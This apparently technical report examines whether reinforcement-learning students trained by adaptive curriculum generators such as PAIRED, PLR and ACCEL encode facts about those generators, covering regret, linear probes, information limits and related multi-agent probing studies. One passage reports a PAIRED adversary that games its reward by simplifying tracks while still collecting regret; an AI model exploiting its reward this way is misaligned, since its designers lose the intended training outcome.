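# Testing whether agents trained on adaptive curricula represent the curriculum generator

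## How adaptive curricula are generated and what the student sees

An adaptive curriculum is a stream of training tasks that a program, the generator, picks for a learning agent, the student, based on how well the student performs. If the student keeps failing in mazes with long corridors, the generator supplies more of them until the failures stop, then moves on to something else. Researchers use such curricula because the resulting agents often cope better with unfamiliar tasks. A student trained entirely on one generator's tasks might also learn information about that generator's settings, its current state, or the quantity it maximises. No study appears to have tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from related experiments. Any test depends on how the generator works and what reaches the student.

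The students in this literature learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. At each time step, the student receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. The student's policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Most students also learn a value function, V, which estimates the return still to come, and several generators depend on it. In practice, the policy is a neural network, and its activations are the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. A student that observes only part of its surroundings usually also has a recurrent memory, called the hidden state, which is a set of activations that the network carries from one time step to the next.

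### Levels and regret

A maze environment has free parameters, written θ, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. Fixing all of them gives one level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, named the problem of choosing levels automatically unsupervised environment design (UED). Later work treats it as a game. The student picks a policy to maximise its return, and the generator picks levels to maximise a utility of its own. If that utility is a constant, every level is as good as any other and the generator samples at random. This is domain randomization, the usual non-adaptive comparison. If the utility is the negative of the student's return, the generator is a minimax adversary. Most adaptive generators aim at a third quantity, regret:

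Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level.

Two example levels show how a minimax adversary differs from a generator that maximises regret. The numbers are illustrative and ignore discounting, but they follow the reward rule of the maze that Dennis and colleagues used. A student that reaches the goal at step M earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where T is the step limit, here 250, and a student that fails earns nothing. In level A a wall seals off the goal, so the best possible return, the student's return and its regret are all 0. In level B the shortest route takes 50 steps, which is worth 0.82. The student reaches the goal in half of its attempts, taking 100 steps and earning 0.64 each time, so its average return is 0.32 and its regret is 0.82 − 0.32 = 0.50. The minimax adversary would choose level A, where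 the student earns least and can learn nothing, while the generator that maximises regret would choose level B.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, the student follows a minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible. The proof assumes that the level-builder and the second agent, which is used to estimate regret, respond jointly to the student. If success and failure are far enough apart in reward, and some policy can solve every solvable level, the minimax regret policy does too. Training isn't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium. A more basic problem is that computing regret requires the best policy for every level, which nobody has, so every practical generator uses a substitute. The substitutes differ enough that we have to read a generator's code to know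 its real objective.

### A generator that learns

Dennis and colleagues named their method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). It trains three networks: an adversary that builds levels, a protagonist (the main student), and an antagonist (a second student whose successes show what is achievable).

A round of training begins with a 15 × 15 grid that is empty except for a border of walls, which leaves 169 free tiles. The adversary's first output places the student, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a block. A block placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so a level can contain fewer than 50. The protagonist and antagonist then each make several attempts at the finished level. The program estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return, and the adversary receives this estimate as its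 reward. If the antagonist's best attempt at level B took 75 steps (again an illustrative figure), the estimate would be 0.73 − 0.32 = 0.41, somewhat below the true 0.50, and if the antagonist never improved, the estimate would miss most of the regret.

This reward favours the easiest level on which the protagonist fails and the antagonist succeeds, because the antagonist gets more reward when the route is short. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder levels to get any reward. Students trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, while students trained with domain randomization never solved it.

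The PAIRED generator's state is mainly the adversary's weights. In a wider sense, it also includes the antagonist's weights, which help set the reward. While building a level, the adversary receives an image of the unfinished level, the step count and a vector of 50 random numbers. None of these inputs describes the student's current skill, so information about the student can reach the generator only through past rewards and the weight updates they cause. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) noted in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that this makes the generator slow to adapt.

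Like the student, the adversary is an agent with observations, actions, a reward and a learned policy. It can also pursue its objective in a way that ruins the curriculum. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied PAIRED in a car-racing environment where the adversary draws the track. The adversary found tracks that suited the antagonist and defeated the protagonist, and after about two million steps the tracks became much simpler. The antagonist still outperformed the protagonist, so the adversary kept collecting reward. After five million steps the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks. A regret-maximising generator therefore can't be reliably identified by checking whether its levels keep getting harder.

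### Generators that keep lists

The other common generators keep a list of scored levels and use a rule to sample from it, instead of learning a policy. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the basic form, PLR. At the start of each episode, the program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it scores the level by the average size of the student's advantage estimates, which measure how far outcomes differed from the predictions of the student's value function. A high score means the student still predicts poorly on that level and so, the argument goes, has more to learn from it.

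The probability of replaying level i mixes two distributions:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S favours levels with high scores. In the version that worked best, it weights each level by 1/rank, raised to a power that sets how strongly it favours top-ranked levels. P_C favours levels that the student has not played for a long time, because their scores describe an older version of the student. For example, three levels might rank first, second and third and have last been played 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. With a power of 1 and ρ = 0.1, the ranks give probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the waiting times give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the mixture is about 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23.

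PLR's state consists of the levels seen so far, their scores, the episode at which each level was last played, and a running episode count, all of which an experimenter can log. The scores come from the student's own value function, so a good part of the generator's state summarizes facts about the student.

A year later Jiang and colleagues made a small change to PLR. In the robust variant the student still plays new levels and the program still scores them, but the student's weights change only after replayed levels. They made the change because, in theory, training on random levels pulls the student away from a minimax regret policy. Their bound on the resulting loss is 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns and p is the probability of a replayed level. With returns between 0 and 1 and replay half the time, the bound equals 1, the full range of returns,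 so it guarantees nothing. Dropping the updates on random levels removes the loss at equilibrium. In car racing, the robust variant did significantly better than the original on replicas of Formula One tracks, with half as many gradient updates. It also produces episodes that are unusual for this report's purposes, because the student's behaviour on a new level can alter the generator's list without the episode changing the student's weights.

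PLR can only find levels that random sampling produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added editing in a method called ACCEL. In the paper's maze experiments, the program starts from empty rooms. It trains the student on a replayed level, makes a few random changes to that level (adding or removing blocks, moving the goal), and lets the student play the edited copy without updating the student's weights. If the copy scores high enough, it joins the list and can be edited in turn. The method assumes that small edits change regret only a little, so levels similar to a useful one are often useful too. The block counts and solution lengths of ACCEL's levels grew well beyond those of the other methods tested.

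ACCEL's state has the same parts as PLR's, but each edited level on its list descends from one that the student had difficulty with earlier, so the list is partly a record of the student's past weaknesses. In these experiments, the editor mutates levels at random and then applies a threshold, with no learned weights. The published algorithm includes an optional step that updates the editor from the scores, which would make the editor more like PAIRED's adversary.

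Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, replaced the score with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student solves the level. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time, as in level B, and is zero for level A. It can also be zero when regret is positive. For example, if the student always solves a version of level B but takes 100 steps where 50 would do, regret is 0.82 − 0.64 = 0.18, but learnability is zero because p = 1.

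The generator, Sampling for Learnability, works in cycles. With the default settings, it draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current student on each and keeps a list of the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The student then trains for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels, half from the list and half random, and then the generator builds a new list. The generator's state is therefore the list and the position in the cycle, and the list does not respond to the student within a cycle.

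The same study casts doubt on whether PLR and ACCEL maximise regret in practice. Both commonly use one of two stand-ins for it. Positive value loss counts only outcomes better than the value function predicted, and maximum Monte Carlo compares the best return so far on a level with the predicted value. Rutherford and colleagues checked both on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, with so much scatter that already mastered levels still received high priority. Poor value estimates were the likely cause, and the analysis used a single trained student in one environment, so the size of the problem may differ elsewhere. Even so, a test for whether a student carries information about "regret"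 could easily use a label that its generator never tracked. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) has since used learnability in PLR's replay formula, with a language model writing the levels.

In game theory, even domain randomization counts as a player, with a constant utility. PLR, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability use a scoring rule that a person wrote, and they are not agents in the ordinary sense. A student could encode information about that rule or the current list of levels, but there are no learned intentions behind either for the student to represent.

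### When the generator acts in the student's world

Unlike these methods, which all keep the generator outside the maze, asymmetric self-play puts it inside. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) splits one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts first, moving through the environment and changing things, and then outputs a stop action. Bob takes over and must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, reach the state where Alice stopped. Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the number of steps Bob takes and γ is here a scaling factor. Alice's reward is γ · max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the number of steps Alice took, so Alice gains when Bob takes longer than Alice did. If Alice needs 10 steps and Bob 25 (illustrative numbers, with γ = 0.1), Alice earns 1.5 and Bob earns −2.5. The easiest way for Alice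 to earn reward is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

Alice is an agent, and its weights are the generator's state. Alice and Bob share an architecture but have separate parameters, so Bob does not start with a copy of the generator inside it. If they shared weights, finding generator information in the student would be almost trivial. Bob still receives more information than a PAIRED student does, because its input includes the target state, which Alice's behaviour directly produces. When Bob faces the real task, that part of the input is set to zero, and in some experiments a separate binary input marks the kind of episode. Bob's input therefore shows explicitly whether Alice set the current task, so a probe that recovered this from Bob's activations would only be recovering an input.

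*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEGen, a method that builds the level during the episode. The level starts empty, and before each of the student's actions, a learned generator fills in whatever has come into the student's view and does not yet exist. This is meant to help the generator learn. PAIRED's adversary must place every object before it receives any reward, whereas DEGen can give each building action the part of the regret score that accrues before the next one. The paper's score, maximised negative advantage, is the highest expected return in a stretch of the episode (the rewards so far plus the value function's forecast) minus the expected return at the end of the stretch. It is large when a promising situation turns out badly, and zero for levels that the student has never solved.

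DEGen's generator is an agent whose state now includes a partly built level that changes during the episode. The student's movement determines when the generator must act and what it must fill in, whereas the walls of an ordinary maze exist before the student sees them. Expectations about how the generator fills unseen space could therefore help the student within the same episode, but it is unknown whether students form them.

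### What reaches the student

Outside these special cases the student gets very little information. In the PAIRED experiments it saw a 5 × 5 window of the maze and a number for the direction it faced, which the network passed to an LSTM, a common type of recurrent memory, with 256 units. The ACCEL student received 147 numbers describing a partial view. Neither student's inputs included the scores, the replay list or the adversary's weights, and Dennis and colleagues state that protagonist and antagonist receive no observations of each other. The generator still affects the student through the levels it selects. If it favours long winding paths, the student will mostly have met those, and the mismatch between its training levels and real-world tasks is called curriculum-induced covariate shift.

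Information about the curriculum can also reach the student through reward. Dennis and colleagues tried training the students on regret instead of the maze's own reward. After each episode, the program subtracted from every step's reward a penalty that depended on the other student's best return on the same level. The penalty could therefore shape the student's weights without appearing in its observations. Training on the maze's own reward produced more complex behaviour, apparently because the regret signal was noisy, but the students in the published transfer tests had trained on regret. Anyone reusing PAIRED needs to know which reward their version uses.

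Memory between episodes would be a third route, but standard practice closes it by resetting the hidden state. The documentation for TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, describes a flag that marks the first step of a new trajectory so that the network disregards the incoming hidden state. On the forum for RLlib, another reinforcement-learning library, a respondent told LukasNothhelfer that the software resets the internal state automatically at the start of each episode. *JaxUED* (2024) is a public UED library that keeps each method in nearly a single file. The page for its domain-randomization example, *Maze DR*, describes an automatic reset to a new random level when an episode ends, but an experimenter still has to check the training code to confirm that the agent's memory resets too. If memory carries over, the hidden state can accumulate evidence about recent levels, and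 hence about what the generator is currently doing. After a reset, anything the hidden state contains about the generator must come from the trained weights and the current episode.

Checking this by experiment now takes little time. UED runs often used to take weeks. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), another public library, reports speed-ups of more than 120 times, and *JaxUED* lists wall-clock times between 1.0 and 1.7 hours.

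The basic tool for examining a student's internal state is the linear probe. An experimenter freezes the trained student, runs it on many levels and records its hidden state h at a chosen step, which is 256 numbers in PAIRED's network. Each record gets a label y, such as the generator's replay score for that level. The probe is the weighted sum w·h + b, with w and b fitted to predict y on some of the levels and then tested on the others. For a yes-or-no label, the same sum is fed into a classifier. If the probe predicts well on the test levels, the hidden state contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract, though the student may not use it. That information may also not be about the generator. If mazes with many walls tend to get high scores, for example, a probe will predict the score from a hidden state that tracks the number of walls but contains nothing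 about the generator.

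## What it would mean for a student to represent the generator

If a probe predicts replay scores from a hidden state that tracks the number of walls, it has found information about the current maze. A researcher could still report that "the student represents the generator", because the phrase covers claims of very different strength. The student might encode any of four things:

1. the current level, such as where the walls of this maze stand;
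2. the distribution of levels it trained on, such as how common dead ends were;
3. the generator's present state, such as which kinds of maze now fill the replay list;
4. the generator's objective, meaning how the generator would respond to performance it has not yet seen.

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, use a notation that helps to keep these apart. At iteration k of training, the generator samples levels from a distribution p_k. An update rule C then turns this distribution and the training history H, which includes the student's returns and success rates, into the next distribution:

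p_{k+1} = C(p_k, H_{k+1})

Claim 2 is about all the distributions the student has encountered so far, claim 3 is about p_k and the scores behind it, and claim 4 is about C and the quantity it serves to maximise.

A student could encode the distribution without encoding the rule. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that one rule can produce different distributions when paired with different students. Two rules can also produce the same levels. Suppose one generator replays mazes that the student fails and another replays long mazes. If the student fails exactly the long mazes, both generators choose the same levels until the student starts solving long ones. Claim 4 therefore has to refer to performance that has not happened yet.

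| Claim | What it predicts | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current level | The hidden state predicts parts of the maze that are out of view. | A probe on the hidden state does no better than a probe on the current observation. |
| 2. Training distribution | Students from different training distributions respond differently to the same ambiguous view. | On identical levels, these students differ no more than students that differ only in random seed. |
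| 3. Generator state | The hidden state predicts the generator's logged state better than the current level does. | The advantage disappears when the current level is identical under different generator states. |
| 4. Generator objective | The student anticipates how the generator will respond to new patterns of success and failure. | A student trained on levels recorded from another student's run anticipates the response equally well. |

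A single failed probe would not refute any of these. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form the probe cannot read. It also argues that a successful probe is good evidence that the information is present.

In this report, a student "encodes" whatever an observer can decode from it, and "represents" only what its own later computation uses and can get wrong. The definition allows for error because a student's picture of its generator could easily be mistaken. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car whose curriculum contains far more icy roads than the real world does. The car may end up driving slowly in fair weather, as if ice were common. A long tradition,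 which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies to language models, bases representation on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On the strictest version of this view, a state can carry only true information, so it can't be mistaken.

### Traces in the weights, inferences in the activations

The generator can affect a student's activations in two ways. The levels it selects during training shape the student's weights, and the level it selects for an episode determines what the student observes in that episode.

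If a student was trained on levels supplied by PLR, the label "trained with PLR" is the same for every activation an experimenter could record from it, so there are no classes for a probe to distinguish. An experimenter can detect this kind of trace only by comparing several students. Obando-Ceron and colleagues made one such comparison in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks, with five runs per method and two billion environment steps per run. Students trained with PLR earned higher returns than students trained with domain randomization, and their internal representations were more similar across inputs. These differences may reveal little about PLR in particular, because episode lengths and value targets also differed between the groups. They do not claim that adaptive replay caused the change.

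Privacy researchers use a more systematic procedure, the property inference attack, to recover a general fact about a model's training data from its weights. *Lessons Learned* (2022) describes the steps. The attacker picks two properties the data might have, builds data sets with each, and trains many "shadow" models on them, all with the target's architecture but different starting weights. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict from a model's weights which property its data had, and applies it to the target. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) plays down the danger to individuals because such attacks reveal only global properties of the data. We want to recover a global property of the curriculum, namely which generator produced it, so the shadow models would be students trained under each candidate generator.

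A similar inference already works in reinforcement learning. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) presents an algorithm that takes a trained policy and several candidate versions of the environment's dynamics, and infers which version the policy trained in. The paper reports high accuracy, but dynamics determine what every action does, so they probably leave a stronger trace in a policy than the choice of levels would. None of this shows that the student itself can use the trace, because the classifier has many students to compare, while the student has only its own weights.

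Testing for a weight trace requires several students unless the fact about training varies from item to item. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small language model on six data sets in sequence, each about different people under made-up names. Within that one model, linear probes could tell names in the first data set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes had not trained on. Accuracy fell to chance when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together from the start. For a PLR student, the equivalent would be a probe for whether the generator last replayed a given maze early or late in training. It is unknown whether a maze-solving student keeps such a record. Facts that hold for the whole run, such as the replay probability or the scoring rule, still require several students.

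### The information limit

Inside one student whose weights no longer change, there is a strict limit on what a probe can find. Let η_t be the student's history up to step t, meaning its observations and actions so far in the episode. If its memory starts from the same reset value each time, the hidden state is a function of that history, which is how Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write it:

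h_t = u(η_t)

Let G be the generator's identity or state, and let I(X; Y) be mutual information, the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. We can split the information that the history and the hidden state jointly hold about G in two ways:

I(η_t, h_t; G) = I(η_t; G) + I(h_t; G | η_t) = I(h_t; G) + I(η_t; G | h_t)

The term I(h_t; G | η_t) is zero, because anyone who has the history can compute the hidden state and learns nothing more from it. The last term cannot be negative. So

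I(h_t; G) ≤ I(η_t; G)

The hidden state cannot hold more about the generator than the student's history does.

Suppose an experimenter resets the student's memory and runs it twice on the same maze, once because PLR picked the maze and once because PAIRED's adversary built it. Students usually sample their actions at random, so the experimenter has to fix the random seed or replay the same actions. If the observations and actions match, so do all the activations, regardless of which generator supplied the maze. If a probe can still distinguish the two runs, the experiment has a fault, such as memory that did not reset or an input that marks the source of the maze.

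The limit applies to each student separately. Two students trained on different generators have different weights, so the function u differs, and the same maze can produce different activations in each. That difference could support claim 2, but it isn't evidence that either student infers which generator it is facing now.

It also affects how to interpret conditional probing (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which measures how much a probe can extract from a network's activations beyond what it can extract from a baseline. Here the baseline would be a description of the level. If the baseline instead contained the student's full history, the hidden state could add no information in the strict sense, and a positive score would mean only that the network had made the information easier to extract. That could still be interesting, since later layers need information in an accessible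 form.

### An ideal observer on an icy road

Sometimes it is easy to calculate how much a history reveals about the generator. In the icy road example, suppose two generators supply roads equally often. One makes each tile icy with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, and the student finds out whether a tile is icy only by driving over it. An ideal observer is a calculator that is given both probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to every tile.

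An icy tile is three times as likely under the 0.6 generator, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that generator by 3. A dry tile is half as likely (0.4 against 0.8), so it halves them. When the 0.6 generator is the true one, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = 0.659 − 0.277 ≈ 0.38 nats per tile,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Ten tiles add about 3.8 nats, which gives typical odds of about 45 to 1. A road with exactly six icy tiles and four dry ones gives the same figure directly, since 3⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 45.6. When the 0.2 generator is true, the evidence grows a little more slowly, at 0.33 nats per tile, and reaches about 28 to 1.

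Individual roads vary a lot around these figures. About one road in six from the 0.6 generator has four or fewer icy tiles among the first ten, and with exactly four the odds are only 1.3 to 1. An observer who always names the likelier generator is right 70% of the time after one tile and about 91% after ten. By the information limit, no probe on a student with reset memory can beat those figures on average, so a reported accuracy of 97% after ten tiles would mean that information had leaked.

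A trained student could plausibly come close to this calculation. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains why this is so for meta-learners, which are networks trained on many tasks with a hidden parameter that they must work out anew in each task. A meta-learner that minimises its loss behaves exactly as if it held a Bayesian probability for the parameter. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that trained networks behaved almost identically to ideal observers, though their internal states could keep details that an ideal observer discards, such as the order of heads and tails. In some tasks, even untrained networks had internal states that resembled the ideal observer's, so a probing experiment needs an untrained student for comparison.

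This argument assumes that both generators appear in training. A student trained only with the 0.6 generator has nothing to infer. The best it can do is treat 0.6 as a constant, which would be reflected in its weights.

A student that matches the ideal observer exactly may still encode only the level. After k icy tiles and d dry ones, the log-odds are k × ln 3 − d × ln 2, a weighted sum that a linear probe can compute from the two counts. If the hidden state keeps a running count of icy and dry tiles, perhaps because the counts help in estimating the car's grip, the probe will recover the odds on the generator exactly. But the counts, and the prediction from them that the next tile is icy with probability 0.59, describe this road rather than the generator.

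A second road from the same generator could separate the two, provided the student's memory carries over. A student that kept only facts about the first road would start again at 0.40, the average of the two ice rates. A student that had inferred something lasting about the generator would start at 0.59. However, a student that starts at 0.59 might have learned only that consecutive roads tend to be alike. This test also does not address claim 4, because neither generator responds to the student.

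### When the information would pay

Training directly encourages the student to encode facts about the generator in its hidden state only if those facts help it earn reward. For them to help, there must be something the student can't observe that affects which action is best and whose probability depends on the generator.

The icy road can meet all three conditions. Suppose driving fast earns 1 on a dry tile and −1 on ice, driving slowly earns 0.3 on either, and the student must choose its speed before it can tell what the next tile is like (illustrative numbers again). Fast driving earns an average of 0.6 per tile under the 0.2 generator, which is better than driving slowly, but −0.2 under the 0.6 generator, which is worse. A student that cannot tell the generators apart should always drive slowly and earn 0.3. One that can will average 0.45, so the information is worth 0.15 per tile. If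 the ice were visible in advance, the student could slow down whenever it saw ice, and knowing the generator would be worth nothing. Jiang and colleagues generalise this point in their analysis of shifted curricula.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *fixing the good regulator theorem* summarises the general argument as follows. A memory that supports optimal choices later must keep all the information those choices need, and a minimal memory keeps nothing else. The post's author corrects this summary, replying that the memory need not keep facts that affect how well a system does without changing what it should do. For example, a generator that makes every maze longer lowers the student's return, but the student does not need to encode the generator if it should search each maze the same way regardless.

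Experiments by Lambrechts and colleagues support this. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions, and measured how much information the hidden states carried about the belief, which is the probability an ideal observer would give to each state of the world. In one task, a sign appears at the start of a corridor and the network must retain it until a junction. With a 50-step corridor, the information rose during training to about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the highest return. But when the researchers added randomly drifting variables that had no bearing on reward, information about these fell during training without vanishing. With four such variables, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the useful ones. A student could therefore carry some information about its generator that it never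 needed, and a probe might find it. The networks also learned by a different method from most students in the curriculum literature, although the researchers expect similar results for policies.

Good performance alone can't show whether a student represents the generator. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an agent that successfully regulates its environment can always be interpreted as having a model of that environment. The theorem doesn't show that this interpretation is the right one, and a simpler model of the agent may describe it better.

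On this reasoning, claims 3 and 4 look unlikely for the usual UED student, which maximises its return within one episode and then has its memory reset. The generator's response to a failure affects only later episodes, which don't count towards the current return, so training does not reward the student for representing that response. Representing the generator's state can increase the return if that state affects something hidden in the current level, such as the ice rate, but the student would have to infer the state from that level alone. The main exceptions are generators that act during the episode, such as DEGen, which fills in the maze as the student moves.

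### Does a replay buffer have an intent?

Claim 4 is about an objective. Calling that objective an "intent" is contentious for PLR's replay list, or buffer. The program ranks levels by a formula and samples from the top, and it is unclear whether its intent includes anything more than that.

One answer is that PLR has an objective but no intent. Under the formal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own causal model of the world. PLR stores levels, scores and the times of past visits, but it has no model of how replaying a level affects the student, so it does not meet this definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that a thermostat does not meet the paper's minimum for being an agent, because it does little more than compare the temperature with a set value.

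The other answer starts from how useful it is to treat PLR as a player. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues modelled it as two teachers who take turns, one that replays levels to maximise regret and one that supplies random levels with no preference among them. That model led them to the robust variant of PLR. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and see whether its behaviour becomes predictable. If having intent only means that a system's behaviour can be predicted this way, then PLR has some intent.

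*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Under this definition, whether a curriculum generator counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, if replaying a level made students worse at it, PLR would record a higher score and replay the level more often, but its designers would rewrite the formula. They made this kind of revision with the robust variant of PLR, after their analysis showed an unwanted effect. PAIRED's adversary qualifies without including its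 designers while it is still training, because it will learn to build other levels if its usual ones stop producing regret. It loses that ability once its weights are frozen, as Kenton and colleagues say of trained policies in general.

Some researchers doubt there is a fact to find here. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats it as a matter of degree.

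An experimenter can mostly avoid this dispute by asking whether "intent" and "objective" lead to different predictions about the next level. For a replay buffer such as PLR's, they don't, so no test on the student could distinguish them, and "objective" is the safer word. For a learning adversary, "intent" also implies that the generator will adapt when its levels stop having their usual effect. A student that expected PLR to adapt in this way would be wrong about its generator.

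The generator's objective should also be defined as what its code computes, even if its designers intended something else. In the most complex Kinetix tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that PLR kept prioritizing levels that the student rarely solved and that had low learnability. A student that had accurately learned this generator's behaviour would expect more of those levels, even though the designers meant PLR's scores to identify levels the student could learn from.

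## The closest existing studies, and why so few test the generator

Nobody appears to have checked whether students form expectations like these. Six differently worded searches of arXiv found no direct study as of December 2026. The searches did not cover the rest of the web, so an informal write-up could exist.

The top result for the most direct query was *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (2024), which deals with the reverse question of how a generator represents its student. Its generator, a learned teacher, records the student's past performance and uses it to choose the next tasks. Other papers also study what information a generator should have about its student. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), the teacher receives only the score on the task the student has just practised, and its reward is the change in that score since the student last trained on the same task. *Teacher-student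 curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) tried giving the teacher the student's weights. The roughly 400,000 weights were too many to use directly, so the researchers compressed them with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the weights vary most. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) gave the teacher a summary based on the student's outputs, and in two environments the teacher needed it to learn an effective curriculum.

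A generator that models its student can choose better tasks, so researchers have an obvious reason to study how generators model students. Evidence on whether students model their generators has to come from research on agents that work with other agents, and from the few studies that examined the internals of students trained on adaptive curricula.

### Reading a partner's destination

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward is highest when each landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide, so each agent does best by going where the others are not. At each step an agent receives 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. None of these numbers gives the others' destinations.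 The agent's network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. They then trained linear probes, with one output per landmark, to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of the episode. They fitted a separate probe for each of the 25 steps and tested it on a held-out quarter of the recorded episodes.

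Readouts from the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and became more accurate as the episode went on. Readouts from the raw observations and the second hidden layer were less accurate, and readouts from the agent's actions were no better than chance. Because of the information limit, the first layer could not add information to the 14 numbers, but it had transformed them so that a weighted sum could extract more of the answer.

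The readouts may have picked up something simpler than an intention. They beat chance at the first step, when the partners had barely moved and the main evidence was the agents' positions. If agents tend to go to the nearest landmark, a network that only computes which landmark is nearest to each agent would pass the test. Similarly, a readout can appear to detect a replay score when the network only represents the number of walls.

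The 33% chance baseline is also lenient. If the three agents end up on different landmarks, knowing one agent's destination leaves two options for each partner, so a guess is right half the time. The activations generally predicted an agent's own destination better than its partners', so part of the accuracy in predicting partners' destinations could come from the agent's own plan.

For these readout figures, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, because agents trained in the ordinary way had developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes where each landmark had exactly one agent, so a readout that ignored the activations and always answered "landmark 3" would look nearly perfect. The same can happen with a label such as "new or replayed level". For example, if a generator replayed old levels 95% of the time,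 a probe that always answered "replayed" would be 95% accurate.

Having favourite landmarks also left the agents unable to cope with unfamiliar partners. Matiisen and colleagues replaced two of the three agents with "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes to its own fixed landmark, leaving one landmark for the trained agent. The table shows results for the same run, without shuffling. The first number in each cell is how often the agent covered that landmark with its usual partners, counting only episodes in which each landmark had exactly one agent. The second is how often the team covered all three landmarks when the Sheldon agents left that one free.

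| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

With their usual partners, these agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. Agent 3 succeeded much more often than that when its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed otherwise, even though its partners were heading straight for two of the landmarks and it only had to cover the third. The other training runs showed a similar pattern.

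The 50–70% readouts come from agents trained with shuffling, but the worst failures come from agents trained without it. The two results therefore don't show that the same agents encoded their partners' goals and failed to act on them. The shuffled agents succeeded about as often with Sheldon partners as with trained ones. This is consistent with their using the encoded goals, although the experiment didn't test this by altering the activations.

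A UED student normally trains with a single generator, so it is more like the unshuffled agents, which could rely on fixed expectations.

### Learning how fast a partner works

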